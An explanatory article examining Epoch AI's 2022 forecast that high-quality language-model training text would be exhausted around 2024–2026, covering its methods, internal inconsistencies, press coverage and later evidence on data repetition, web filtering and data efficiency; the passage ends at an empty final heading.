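# Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2026

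## What did Epoch AI forecast in 2022?

In November 2022, six researchers at Epoch, a new organisation that studies trends in machine learning and is now called Epoch AI, forecast when AI developers would run out of fresh training data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected the largest training datasets to match the whole supply of high-quality text before 2026. They gave a range of 2030 to 2050 for the much larger supply of ordinary internet text, and 2030 to 2060 for images. The forecast is usually associated with 2026, which is slightly misleading. The researchers' central estimate for high-quality text was 2024, and it depended on existing trends continuing, an assumption they called unrealistic.

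### Why the amount of text matters

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a passage. A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. The text doesn't need to be labeled, so almost any text can be used. The developer chooses how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it is trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of computation, or compute, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

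Until 2022, developers mostly spent their growing budgets on bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. This was consistent with the prevailing scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues, who published the law in 2020, recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

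Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) redid this work at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got a different answer. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to find the compute-optimal split, the combination of model size and data that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute. They assumed that the best number of tokens grows as a power of compute, and three methods of fitting gave exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, compared with 0.27 in the older law. An exponent of about one half for data leaves about one half for model size, so a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on about twice as many tokens. Their estimates run from 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters to 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion, and the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter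 comes from these estimates.

DeepMind then tested the rule with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on nearly every other test. The result was convincing, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that it was a single comparison at large scale.

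Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that, under DeepMind's rule, a model the size of MT-NLG should have trained on 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. That is just under 9 trillion words, about Epoch's central estimate of all the high-quality text available in 2022. Training one model of a size that already existed would therefore have used about all of that text.

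The rule of 20 also ignores the cost of running a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A small model trained on a great deal of text is cheap to run, and developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. These counts include repeated passes over the same text, so they overstate the demand for distinct text. Still, the demand for text per parameter has turned out larger than DeepMind's rule implies.

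### From a blog post to a forecast

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist saw the problem early. In July 2022 he published "chinchilla's wild implications" on the forum LessWrong, and argued that data had already replaced model size as the thing holding language models back. The argument uses a formula from the DeepMind paper for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

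$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The first term, $E$, is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. With DeepMind's fitted constants, Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty is about 0.25. Making Gopher infinitely large would therefore have improved it very little, about a fifth as much as training it on unlimited text could have.

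The amount of available text therefore matters, but nostalgebraist complained that the literature was too vague to determine it. He made an estimate anyway, and according to Villalobos and colleagues, it implied enough text to train a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have about 112 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, and would be trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

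The post gave no date, and Epoch was well placed to supply one. It had launched earlier in 2022 with seven founders, six of whom wrote the data paper. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* described its mission as clarifying when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as the industrial revolution's. To do this, it collected data on past trends in machine learning and extrapolated them. By the autumn its researchers had a database of more than 200 training datasets and a projection of future compute. They started from nostalgebraist's argument and added explicit models of growth in dataset size and in the supply of data, to estimate when dataset size would catch up with the supply.

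### What "running out" means

The paper defines exhaustion more narrowly than its title suggests, as the point at which the largest training dataset equals the data stock. Dataset size is the number of distinct words or images a model trains on. The data stock is the estimated total of such data that exists and could be used for training.

The text remains available after a developer exhausts the stock in this sense, and that developer or any other can train on it again. Repeated passes don't count towards dataset size, so a developer that has exhausted the stock could still buy more compute and train for longer. In the projections, datasets grow quickly until they reach the size of the stock, then only as fast as people produce new data, which is a few percent a year. Pablo Villalobos, the paper's first author, later compared the situation to peak oil in heise online's interview *AI training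 with synthetic data*. He described it as a transition in which developers need to find other sources of knowledge once models have learned most of what they can from the internet.

Epoch AI had reason to think that running out of new text would slow the progress of language models, other things being equal. On its reading of the scaling laws, about half of the models' improvement over the previous four years had come from training on more data.

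How soon text runs out depends heavily on what counts as usable. Developers prefer to train on books, news, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and selected web pages, because models trained on such text perform better. According to Villalobos and colleagues, text from all these sources has passed some filter for usefulness, and they made this their working definition of high-quality text. For example, peer reviewers vet papers, Wikipedia's editors remove faulty content, and Reddit users vote on links to web pages. They called the far larger general stock, most of it written by ordinary internet users, low-quality text. The labels describe where text comes from and are a rough proxy for how much a model learns from it. Villalobos and colleagues knew of no research on how much low-quality text it takes to replace high-quality text, so they made a separate forecast for each stock. They made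 only one forecast for images because they had no good way of telling high quality from low.

### The dates

Epoch AI projected dataset sizes in two ways for each stock. The historical projection extends the past growth rate of datasets. The compute projection takes the computing power Epoch expected developers to have each year and uses DeepMind's scaling law to find the compute-optimal amount of data. The table gives the median year of exhaustion under each projection, with the 90% interval in brackets. Years are decimal, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

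| Data stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5 to 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2 to 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4 to 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6 to 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037 to 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032 to 2049.8] |

Under the compute projection, high-quality text had a 50% chance of running out by early February 2024, about fifteen months after publication, and the interval began in March 2023. The two projections nearly agree for high-quality text because they start from the same point and have little time to diverge. For low-quality text, the compute projection is eight years later than the other, while for images it is the earlier of the two. The image row deserves the least weight because Epoch AI spent less time on it and suggested treating its estimates of the image stock as lower bounds, which would make the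 dates too early.

Epoch AI's 2022 paper gives different dates in different sections for when high-quality text will run out. The 2026 date appears in the abstract, which says "likely before 2026", and in the conclusion, which drops "likely" and says high-quality text "will be exhausted by 2026". The key takeaways, on the same page as the abstract, say "between 2023 and 2027". The results section says the stock will "almost surely be exhausted before 2027" if current trends continue, and the discussion says it "seems likely to be exhausted by 2027". The dates for the other two stocks also vary. Low-quality text runs out between 2030 and 2050 in the abstract but between 2030 and 2040 in the conclusion, and the range for images ends in 2060 in some places and 2070 in others.

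These phrases mostly describe the late edge of the distribution. If the 90% intervals leave 5% on each side, then under the historical projection there was only about a 5% chance that high-quality text would last beyond September 2025, and under the compute projection beyond April 2025. "Before 2026" is a safe rounding of that. It was never the authors' best guess, which was some time in 2024, and at least some researchers read it that way: Muennighoff and colleagues cited the forecast as exhaustion by 2024. The difference matters for judging the forecast later, since someone who takes 2026 as the central estimate grants it nearly two extra years. (A further source of confusion is that Epoch replaced the paper in 2024 with a revision that has the same main title and later dates.)

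### What the authors believed

All six dates are estimates of when datasets would reach the stock if datasets and data production kept to their trends. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the summary that Epoch posted on its website on 10 November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote that all of their conclusions rested on the "unrealistic assumptions" that these trends would continue and that nobody would make major innovations in data efficiency, the amount a model learns from a given quantity of data. They also described the uncertainty about the model itself as very high. The 90% intervals don't include that uncertainty. They show only how much the answer varies within the model, so a reader who takes them as the researchers' actual confidence will think the researchers were far surer than they were.

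Epoch AI had several reasons for doubting that the trends would hold. Developers had never been short of unlabelled data, so hardly anyone had needed to use it efficiently, and Epoch suspected that efficiency would be easy to improve. It cited early results such as language models that look up documents while they work and EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns from unusually little experience. Someone might also build a good automatic filter for finding high-quality text among the low-quality text. Synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models generate, could make the stock practically infinite, although Epoch didn't know how useful or costly it would be.

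The scaling law could also be wrong, as the previous one, from 2020, had been. A footnote in the paper gives the 2020 law's recommendation as a fivefold increase in data for each tenfold increase in compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues report it as a 5.5-fold increase in model size and only a 1.8-fold increase in data. Epoch AI seems to have swapped the figures for data and model size. The error doesn't affect the forecast dates, because the compute projection uses the DeepMind law, but it obscures the fact that correcting the 2020 law had raised the demand for data.

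The authors put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the scaling of machine learning models by 2040 at about 20%. They measured scaling by training compute and didn't say how much of a slowdown would count as significant. This estimate is consistent with their forecast that high-quality text would "almost surely" run out before 2027. That forecast covers one dataset and one stock of text and assumes that nobody adapts, while the 20% is for a slowdown in the growth of compute over eighteen years, with every kind of adaptation allowed. Someone could expect high-quality text to run out in 2024 on current trends and still think developers will probably find a way round it.

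The 20% also came from outside the model. Epoch polled some of its own team members and took the geometric mean of their answers, which gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average would. For answers of 10% and 40%, the geometric mean is 20% and the ordinary average is 25%. The figure summarises informed opinion inside one small organisation. It was also the only probability Epoch gave for whether a shortage of data would hold AI back, which was the question most readers cared about.

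## How were the exhaustion dates calculated?

Datasets grow much faster than the data stock, so each exhaustion date depends mostly on the size of the gap between them in 2022 and how quickly datasets were closing it.

### How fast datasets grow

The growth rate comes from an earlier study by Villalobos and Ho, two of the forecast's six authors. *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022) described Epoch's database of training datasets, which included those of 79 language models. A model qualified if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, if it had advanced the state of the art, or if it had clear historical importance or an important use. The language datasets had grown about ten-million-fold since 1990. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that they doubled every 15.8 months, with an interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months, which is equivalent to growth of 69% a year, with a range of 49% to 110%.

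This rate describes notable models in general, but the historical projection applies it to the largest dataset of 2022, the 1.87 trillion words used to train Google's FLAN model, rounded to 2 trillion. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on about 240 billion words, so the projection starts roughly eight times higher than it would if it were based on those models. Starting from the largest dataset is consistent with the definition of exhaustion, but it makes the level of the whole curve depend on a single outlier. The rate could also be too low, since Villalobos and Ho saw signs that growth had sped up since 2014, although they had too few models to be confident.

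The authors thought that extending the past trend was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in compute had driven it. This is why they added the compute projection. Under DeepMind's scaling law, the compute-optimal dataset grows with the square root of training compute:

$$D \propto \sqrt{C}$$

A hundred times as much compute therefore calls for ten times as much text. The estimates of future compute were based on Epoch AI's earlier work, *Projecting compute trends*, which starts from the finding that training compute had doubled about every 6 months since the advent of deep learning, compared with about every 20 months before. Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy for long, so growth in the simulations gradually slows towards the earlier rate. Epoch AI gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast trend could continue for about 8 more years, 20% to one with about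 12 years and 5% to one with about 18.

Because dataset size grows with the square root of compute, datasets take twice as long to double. While compute doubles every 6 months, datasets double every 12, faster than the historical rate of every 15.8 months. Once compute takes 20 months to double, datasets take 40. The compute projection therefore rises faster than the historical one at first and more slowly later.

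### How much ordinary text exists

Internet users write most of the text online, so Villalobos and colleagues modelled the yearly production of low-quality text as a product of three factors:

$$\text{new words per year} = \text{population} \times \text{share online} \times \text{words per user}$$

Epoch took population from the United Nations' projections and fitted an S-curve to the share of people using the internet, which rose from almost nothing in 1990 to over 60% of the world. For simplicity, it assumed that each user produces a constant number of words per year. It multiplied these together to get the words produced each year, then added up the years to get the total stock. As a test, Epoch fitted the same type of curve, population multiplied by an S-curve, to monthly submissions on Reddit, and it matched better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. This is some support for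 the growth rate, which is about 7% a year now and falls to about 1% by 2100. The test doesn't check the number of words, which Epoch had to estimate by combining five very different figures.

| Method | Median stock, trillion words | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 51.6 to 6,530 |
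| Common Crawl | 96.2 | 44.5 to 284 |
| All five combined | 741 | 68.5 to 71,300 |

The speech estimate assumes that a person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices handle 0.5% to 50% of them, including in phone calls. The second estimate assumes that each internet user produces 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. The third adds up speech on YouTube, tweets and blog posts, and assumes that these make up 5% to 40% of the internet. The fourth multiplies tens of billions of indexed websites by 500 to 50,000 words each. The last extrapolates from the new text in each monthly release of Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages.

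The highest median is about 1,500 times the lowest, so the five estimates aren't really of the same quantity, as the authors acknowledged. They trusted the two most theoretical models least, and those supply the high end of the combined range. They suggested reading the range as a scale of the effort put into collecting text. About 100 trillion words are very likely available to a single well-funded company such as Google, and about 1,000 trillion to all the big technology companies together. A worldwide project that recorded all text messages, phone calls and video meetings over several years might collect 10,000 trillion, but the authors considered such a project far outside what is politically acceptable.

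On the authors' reading, the combined median of 741 trillion words is much closer to what all the companies could pool than to what one could gather alone. But the demand curve tracks the largest single dataset, which one company normally builds. At the historical growth rate, a company limited to 100 trillion words would run out more than four years before one with access to 741 trillion. If that reading is right, the forecast date for low-quality text is probably too late for any developer working alone.

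It is also unclear which languages the stock covers. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues described it as English text, but the model includes internet users worldwide, and no discount for other languages appears in the appendices.

### Nine trillion words of good text

For high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues worked backwards from three datasets that developers were already using: The Pile, a public collection; MassiveText, which DeepMind built; and the training data for Google's PaLM model. About half the text in these datasets came from ordinary web users, mostly through filtered web pages. Books supplied 15% to 20%, scientific papers 10% to 20%, and code and news less than 10% each. The researchers then estimated how many words of books, papers and code exist and scaled the total up.

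- **Books: 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words.** This averages two methods. One starts from the number of books that publishers bring out each year, about which the appendix is frank: "But I don't trust this estimate." The other starts from the 12 million e-books on Amazon's Kindle and the 20 million books in the Internet Archive's digital library, and assumes 10 to 30 million digital books in all. Both assume 100,000 words per book.
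- **Papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words.** There were about 114 million English-language scientific articles on the web in 2014. The authors added 50% for growth since then, which gives at most 170 million, at 6,000 words each.
- **Code: 0.32 to 4.2 trillion words.** The website GitHub held between 21 and 65 terabytes of public code. Only about a quarter of that is source code, because repositories also store their own history. The authors counted a terabyte as 200 billion "words" and acknowledged that it isn't clear what a word of code is.

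The last step assumes that books, papers and code make up between 30% and 50% of a good dataset, as in the three examples:

$$\text{high-quality stock} = \frac{\text{books} + \text{papers} + \text{code}}{0.3 \text{ to } 0.5}$$

The low ends of the three ranges add up to about 1.5 trillion words and the high ends to 7 trillion, so the most extreme combinations of inputs give about 3 trillion and 23 trillion. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and the paper's interval is narrower, at 4.6 to 17 trillion, with a central estimate of 9 trillion. Code contributes most of the uncertainty. At the top of its range, code exceeds books and papers combined, even though it made up less than a tenth of the datasets the estimate was modeled on.

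Epoch AI expected the stock of high-quality text to grow by 4% to 5% a year. Scientists, authors and programmers produce much of this text, and Epoch reasoned that their output depends more on the size of the economy than on the number of people online. The world economy grows by about 4% a year, and rich countries have steadily spent about 2% of their income on research and development for two decades.

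The problem with the estimate is its figure for web text. If books, papers and code are 40% of the total, then 9 trillion words contain 3.6 trillion words of them and 5.4 trillion words of everything else, mostly web pages. Nobody measured those 5.4 trillion words. The figure comes from assuming that the total has the same proportions as a dataset from 2022. If libraries digitised twice as many books, the formula would also give a higher figure for good web text, even though the web hadn't changed.

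This could matter a lot, because Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl alone held 96 trillion words, and the 9 trillion figure has room for only about 6% of it. The calculation doesn't establish whether the other 94% is mostly rubbish. Developers in 2022 had chosen a mixture that worked well when they needed far less text than existed, so their choice is weak evidence of how much web text they could use if they had to. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues described their old assumption as "roughly an even mix" of web text and curated sources, and dropped it after other researchers had tested it.

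### Images

The image forecast follows the same steps with weaker inputs. The largest image dataset held 3 billion images, and image datasets had doubled in size every 41.5 months. A few datasets since about 2016 were far above that trend, and Epoch couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. Epoch also knew less about scaling laws for images. Images have no standard size, so a thumbnail counts for as much as a high-resolution photograph.

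Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of images by combining a market research firm's figure of 1.3 trillion with their own figure of 9.5 trillion. They based theirs on photographs on social media and videos on YouTube, counting each second of usable video as one image. The combined median is 4.4 trillion, but the interval printed beside it is 8.1 to 23 trillion. A median can't lie below its own interval, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

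### Working the crossing by hand

With these inputs, anyone can check the date for high-quality text on a calculator. Datasets start at 2 trillion words in October 2022 and grow by 69% a year. The stock starts at 9 trillion and grows by 4.5%. They are equal after $t$ years, when

$$2 \times 1.69^{t} = 9 \times 1.045^{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln(9/2)}{\ln(1.69/1.045)} \approx 3.1$$

The calculation puts exhaustion in late 2025. The low stock estimate of 4.6 trillion words gives mid-2024, and the high estimate of 17 trillion gives early 2027. The range of dates is narrow despite the rough stock estimate because doubling or halving the stock moves the date by only about 17 months.

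However, the paper's median under the historical projection is 2024.5, about 17 months earlier than the hand-worked date. The hand-worked date falls slightly outside the paper's 90% interval, which ends in September 2025. The formula gives 2024.5 only with a stock at the very bottom of its range, a starting dataset of 4 trillion words instead of 2 trillion, or datasets that double every 9 months, which is faster than the fast end of the paper's interval. Uncertainty in the inputs doesn't account for the difference, since errors are about as likely to make the crossing later as earlier. The paper and its appendices give no explanation.

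The other two stocks have the same problem. Even if people had stopped producing new data altogether in 2022, datasets growing at the historical rates would not reach the median stock of low-quality text until 2034, or the median stock of images until 2059. The paper's median exhaustion dates are earlier, at 2032.4 for low-quality text and 2046 for images.

The compute projection is a bit harder to check. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal dataset is

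$$D = \sqrt{\frac{C}{0.3}} \text{ tokens}$$

Epoch AI's median projection for 2025 was $10^{25.9}$ operations for the largest training run. A run that size would need 16 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion words, which is more than the whole high-quality stock. If the figure applies to the start of 2025, the curves cross in mid-2024, reasonably close to the paper's median of 2024.1 but about half a year later. The gap is much larger for low-quality text, and in the opposite direction. The same compute figures give a crossing around 2033, while the paper gives 2040.5.

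The hand calculation still agrees with the paper that developers were within a few years of using up the high-quality stock, as the paper defined it. "Before 2026" was a safe rounding of the paper's intervals, but the published inputs put the chance of exhaustion before 2026 close to 50%.

### The limitations the authors listed

Villalobos and colleagues divided their caveats into those about the demand curve and those about the supply curve. On the demand side, they emphasized data efficiency most. If a new training method halved the text that a model needs, and developers cut their datasets to match, high-quality text would last about 17 months longer. Efficiency would have to keep improving by nearly 70% a year to cancel the growth in demand completely.

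Compute might also grow more slowly than projected because of technical obstacles, disrupted supply chains or investors who become less willing to spend. The scaling law might be wrong too, which could move the date in either direction. Epoch AI also considered multimodal models, which train on several kinds of data at once. If learning from images or video makes a model better with language, the separate stocks of data become one much larger stock, and calculating a date for text alone makes less sense.

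Epoch AI didn't list the possibility that developers would deliberately use more than the compute-optimal amount of data, as they now routinely do. This practice brings exhaustion forward, whereas nearly everything on the list would delay it.

Besides synthetic data, the authors considered large economic changes that could create new sources of data. Their example was self-driving cars, which would record enormous amounts of road video. Governments and large companies could also pay for more data, or take it through widespread screen recording or mass surveillance. The authors thought such efforts would be most relevant to high-quality data in narrow fields.

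Their last caveat is that someone might build a better filter for finding good text in poor sources. If such a filter could keep a fifth of Common Crawl instead of the 6% that the recipe allows, the high-quality stock would rise from 9 trillion words to about 23 trillion. At the same growth rates, the crossing date calculated by hand would move from late 2025 to late 2027.

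## How was the forecast received, and did the objections hold up?

Most people who heard of the forecast heard of it from journalists, who often wrote that high-quality text could run out "as early as 2026". Villalobos and colleagues actually thought 2026 was close to the latest likely date, not the earliest.

### The press coverage

Tammy Xu gave the date this way in MIT Technology Review in November 2022, two weeks after Epoch announced the forecast. Her article, *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*, was otherwise careful. She said the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and she asked outside researchers for their views. Swabha Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California suggested that developers could redefine which text counts as high quality, or train on the same text several times. Percy Liang of Stanford pointed out that small models trained on good data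 can beat larger models trained on worse data. These points, along with synthetic data, which the paper had already raised, became the main objections to the forecast.

New Scientist wrote in January 2023 that the supply of high-quality training text could run out within three years, "stalling AI progress", according to the opening paragraphs in Kowatek's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023), a repost of the article. Epoch had claimed much less. Its dates assumed that nobody would adapt, and it put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at about 20%.

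The legal scholar Rita Matulionyte covered the forecast in November 2023 in The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI*. She kept the forecast's main condition, writing that high-quality text would run out before 2026 if current training trends continued, and listed more efficient algorithms, synthetic data and deals with publishers as ways to avoid a shortage. She made one mistake, describing the image forecast as covering "low-quality" images, a category the paper does not have.

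Over about two weeks in April 2024, publications gave several dates for when the text would run out. Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal that Epoch saw a 50% chance that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by mid-2024 and a 90% chance by 2026. She added that Epoch planned to move its estimate to 2028. Her account was the most faithful of the popular ones. A few days later, Cade Metz and colleagues wrote in the New York Times that companies could run through the internet's high-quality data "as soon as 2026", a passage HealthExec quoted in *The well for AI training data is running dry*. Stanford's annual AI Index then repeated the old central estimate of 2024, and Palazzolo wrote in The Information, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, that the text would probably run out that year.

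The Index publicised a date that Epoch was about to abandon. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that there would still be enough public text in five or six years. Epoch had become less sure that models need to train only on high-quality text.

Metz and colleagues focused mainly on how companies were trying to get more text. They reported that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos and that Meta had discussed buying a publishing house. This is weak evidence that text was already running out, or that it would by any particular date, because a developer that believes in scaling wants more good text whether or not the supply is nearly exhausted.

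Epoch published a revised forecast in June 2024, with a range of 2026 to 2032 for public text. The Associated Press could then correctly write "as early as 2026", but only because the new range, which covers a much larger stock of text, happened to start about where the old one had ended. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*, explained that the date had moved, but used "overtrain" to mean training repeatedly on the same sources. Overtraining means using more data than is compute-optimal, which makes text run out sooner, whereas repetition makes it last longer.

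Live Science's headline, *AI models could devour all of the internet’s written knowledge by 2026*, gives only the early end of the new range. In the article, Villalobos said he would expect "a relative stagnation in the field" if chatbots used up the data and data efficiency did not improve further. A December 2024 feature in Nature gave the new central date of 2028 and quoted Villalobos as saying, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies."

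### "Data wall" and "peak data"

The idea got its popular name, the "data wall", around the same time. The phrase isn't in Epoch's 2022 paper, and it's unclear who coined it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it as a section heading in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his widely read *Situational Awareness* essays of June 2024, and didn't credit Epoch there. He probably didn't invent it, since a Silverton Consulting blogger, who used it as the title of the post *The Data Wall*, had heard it at an industry event a few days before reading Aschenbrenner. A LessWrong post of 10 June was already titled *The data wall is important*.

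Aschenbrenner argued that leading models already used much of the available web, since Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens and Common Crawl contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He thought progress would level off without new methods, but his best guess was that the labs would find them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw a 10% chance that developers would not have enough data to continue scaling, according to BigDATAwire.

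At a conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," and predicted that "pre-training as we know it will end". The Verge reported his remarks in an article reposted by Low (2024) in *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so Sutskever was predicting the end of one method, not of progress in AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in The Star's *Is tech industry already on cusp of artificial intelligence slowdown?* (2024) that scaling was no longer bringing the same progress, though he expected existing techniques to keep improving AI in some ways.

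Neither metaphor fits Epoch's definition of exhaustion well, since developers can reuse the text and people keep writing more each year.

The debate has since moved beyond web text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, among other bottlenecks, whether AI developers would need millions of recordings of people doing every kind of job. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid, self-accelerating improvement in AI but wouldn't prevent it.

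### Training on the same text again

Epoch hadn't listed repeated passes among its forecast's limitations, and developers at the time usually trained large models on most of their text only once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested Swayamdipta's suggestion in 2023 with about 400 training runs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size with four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

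They then fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that the researchers estimated at about 15.4. Each pass adds a little less than the one before. The table shows what the formula implies.

| Passes | Value of all passes, as a multiple of the distinct text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
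|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. Aschenbrenner wrote that returns fall "extremely fast to nil" after 16 passes, which is a bit too pessimistic, since the sixteenth pass is still worth over a third as much as new text. However, the total benefit can never exceed that of 16.4 times as much distinct text, regardless of how much compute a developer uses.

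This result doesn't change the exhaustion date as Epoch defined it, but it does mean that a shortage would start to cause problems later. If repetition makes the stock as useful as 3.7 times as much text, developers gain about 2.7 years at the growth rates used in the 2022 paper. Even unlimited repetition gives them less than six. Repetition was a good objection to the idea that a shortage was imminent, but it could only postpone the problem.

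Later work suggests that the limit depends partly on how developers train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained on only 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. They combined the predictions of several models and used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. They estimated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the best result their approach could reach. The experiment makes it hard to treat 16.4 as a fixed limit, though the dataset was tiny by commercial standards and the gain might differ for a leading model.

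### Good text from the open web

Epoch had listed better filtering as a possibility, and of its caveats, this one most weakened the 9-trillion-word estimate. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested it in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They extracted the main text from Common Crawl pages and removed non-English text, spam, repetitive passages and duplicates, which eliminated nearly 90% of the documents. Models with 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters trained on the remaining text outperformed models trained on The Pile, a mixture of web pages and curated sources.

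The filtered dataset, RefinedWeb, had 5 trillion tokens, or about 4 trillion words. That is less than the roughly 5.4 trillion words that Epoch's recipe had left for web pages and other sources besides books, papers and code. RefinedWeb undermined Epoch's reason for assuming a limit, even though it was too small to prove that there was more good web text than Epoch had assumed. If a model can do well on web text alone, developers don't need to keep web pages in a fixed proportion to books and papers, and the scarcity of books and papers no longer determines the size of the stock. Epoch dropped its assumption of a roughly even mix for this reason.

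In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) produced 15 trillion tokens of English web text, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than Epoch's whole estimate of high-quality text. Some of this text is repeated, because they removed duplicates within each release of Common Crawl but not between releases.

The same work also shows that quality still matters. The researchers used a model to pick out educational pages, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Training a small model on these instead of the full collection raised its score on the MMLU exam questions from 33% to 37%. Swayamdipta was right that there is no sharp line between high- and low-quality text, but training on lower-quality text does make models somewhat worse, and the best web text is much scarcer than text that is merely usable.

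Private text could extend the stock further. Villalobos told Nature that messages, transcripts and other proprietary content might hold another quadrillion tokens, but that much of it is duplicated or low quality. Even if one developer could legally use all of it, he expected it to delay the bottleneck by only a year and a half. Meanwhile, website owners were restricting crawlers' access to some public text. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that among the most heavily used, highest-quality web sources in three datasets, the share of restricted tokens rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

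### Smaller models on better data

Liang objected that running out of new text would slow progress only if models improve mainly by training on more of it. The constants in DeepMind's loss formula describe one kind of text and one way of training, so a developer who finds better text or a better method can lower the loss with the same number of tokens. Epoch had conceded most of this by naming data efficiency as a major uncertainty.

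Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an early test in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens of carefully chosen code and synthetic textbooks. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%.

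This is a striking result, but writing short Python functions is a narrow skill, and a model can learn it without knowing much about anything else. The textbooks also came from GPT-3.5, which had learned from a vast amount of human text. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto made a more modest version of the argument when he told O'Brien that developers don't necessarily need ever larger models, since they can build specialised ones for particular tasks.

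Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote *Will scaling work?* in December 2023 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic expects high-quality text to run out "next year", which matches Epoch's central estimate, and argues that one-off efficiency gains can't keep up with an exponentially growing need for data. That argument holds if developers keep relying on ordinary pretraining. Within a year, though, OpenAI had released o1, which spends more time reasoning before it answers and depends more on reinforcement learning, where a model tries to solve problems and gets feedback on its answers. Longpre told Nature that this added a new but expensive dimension to scaling. Developers could now improve a model by using compute for practice instead of for training on more web pages, so running out of text was much less likely to slow progress than it had seemed in 2022.

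### Text written by models

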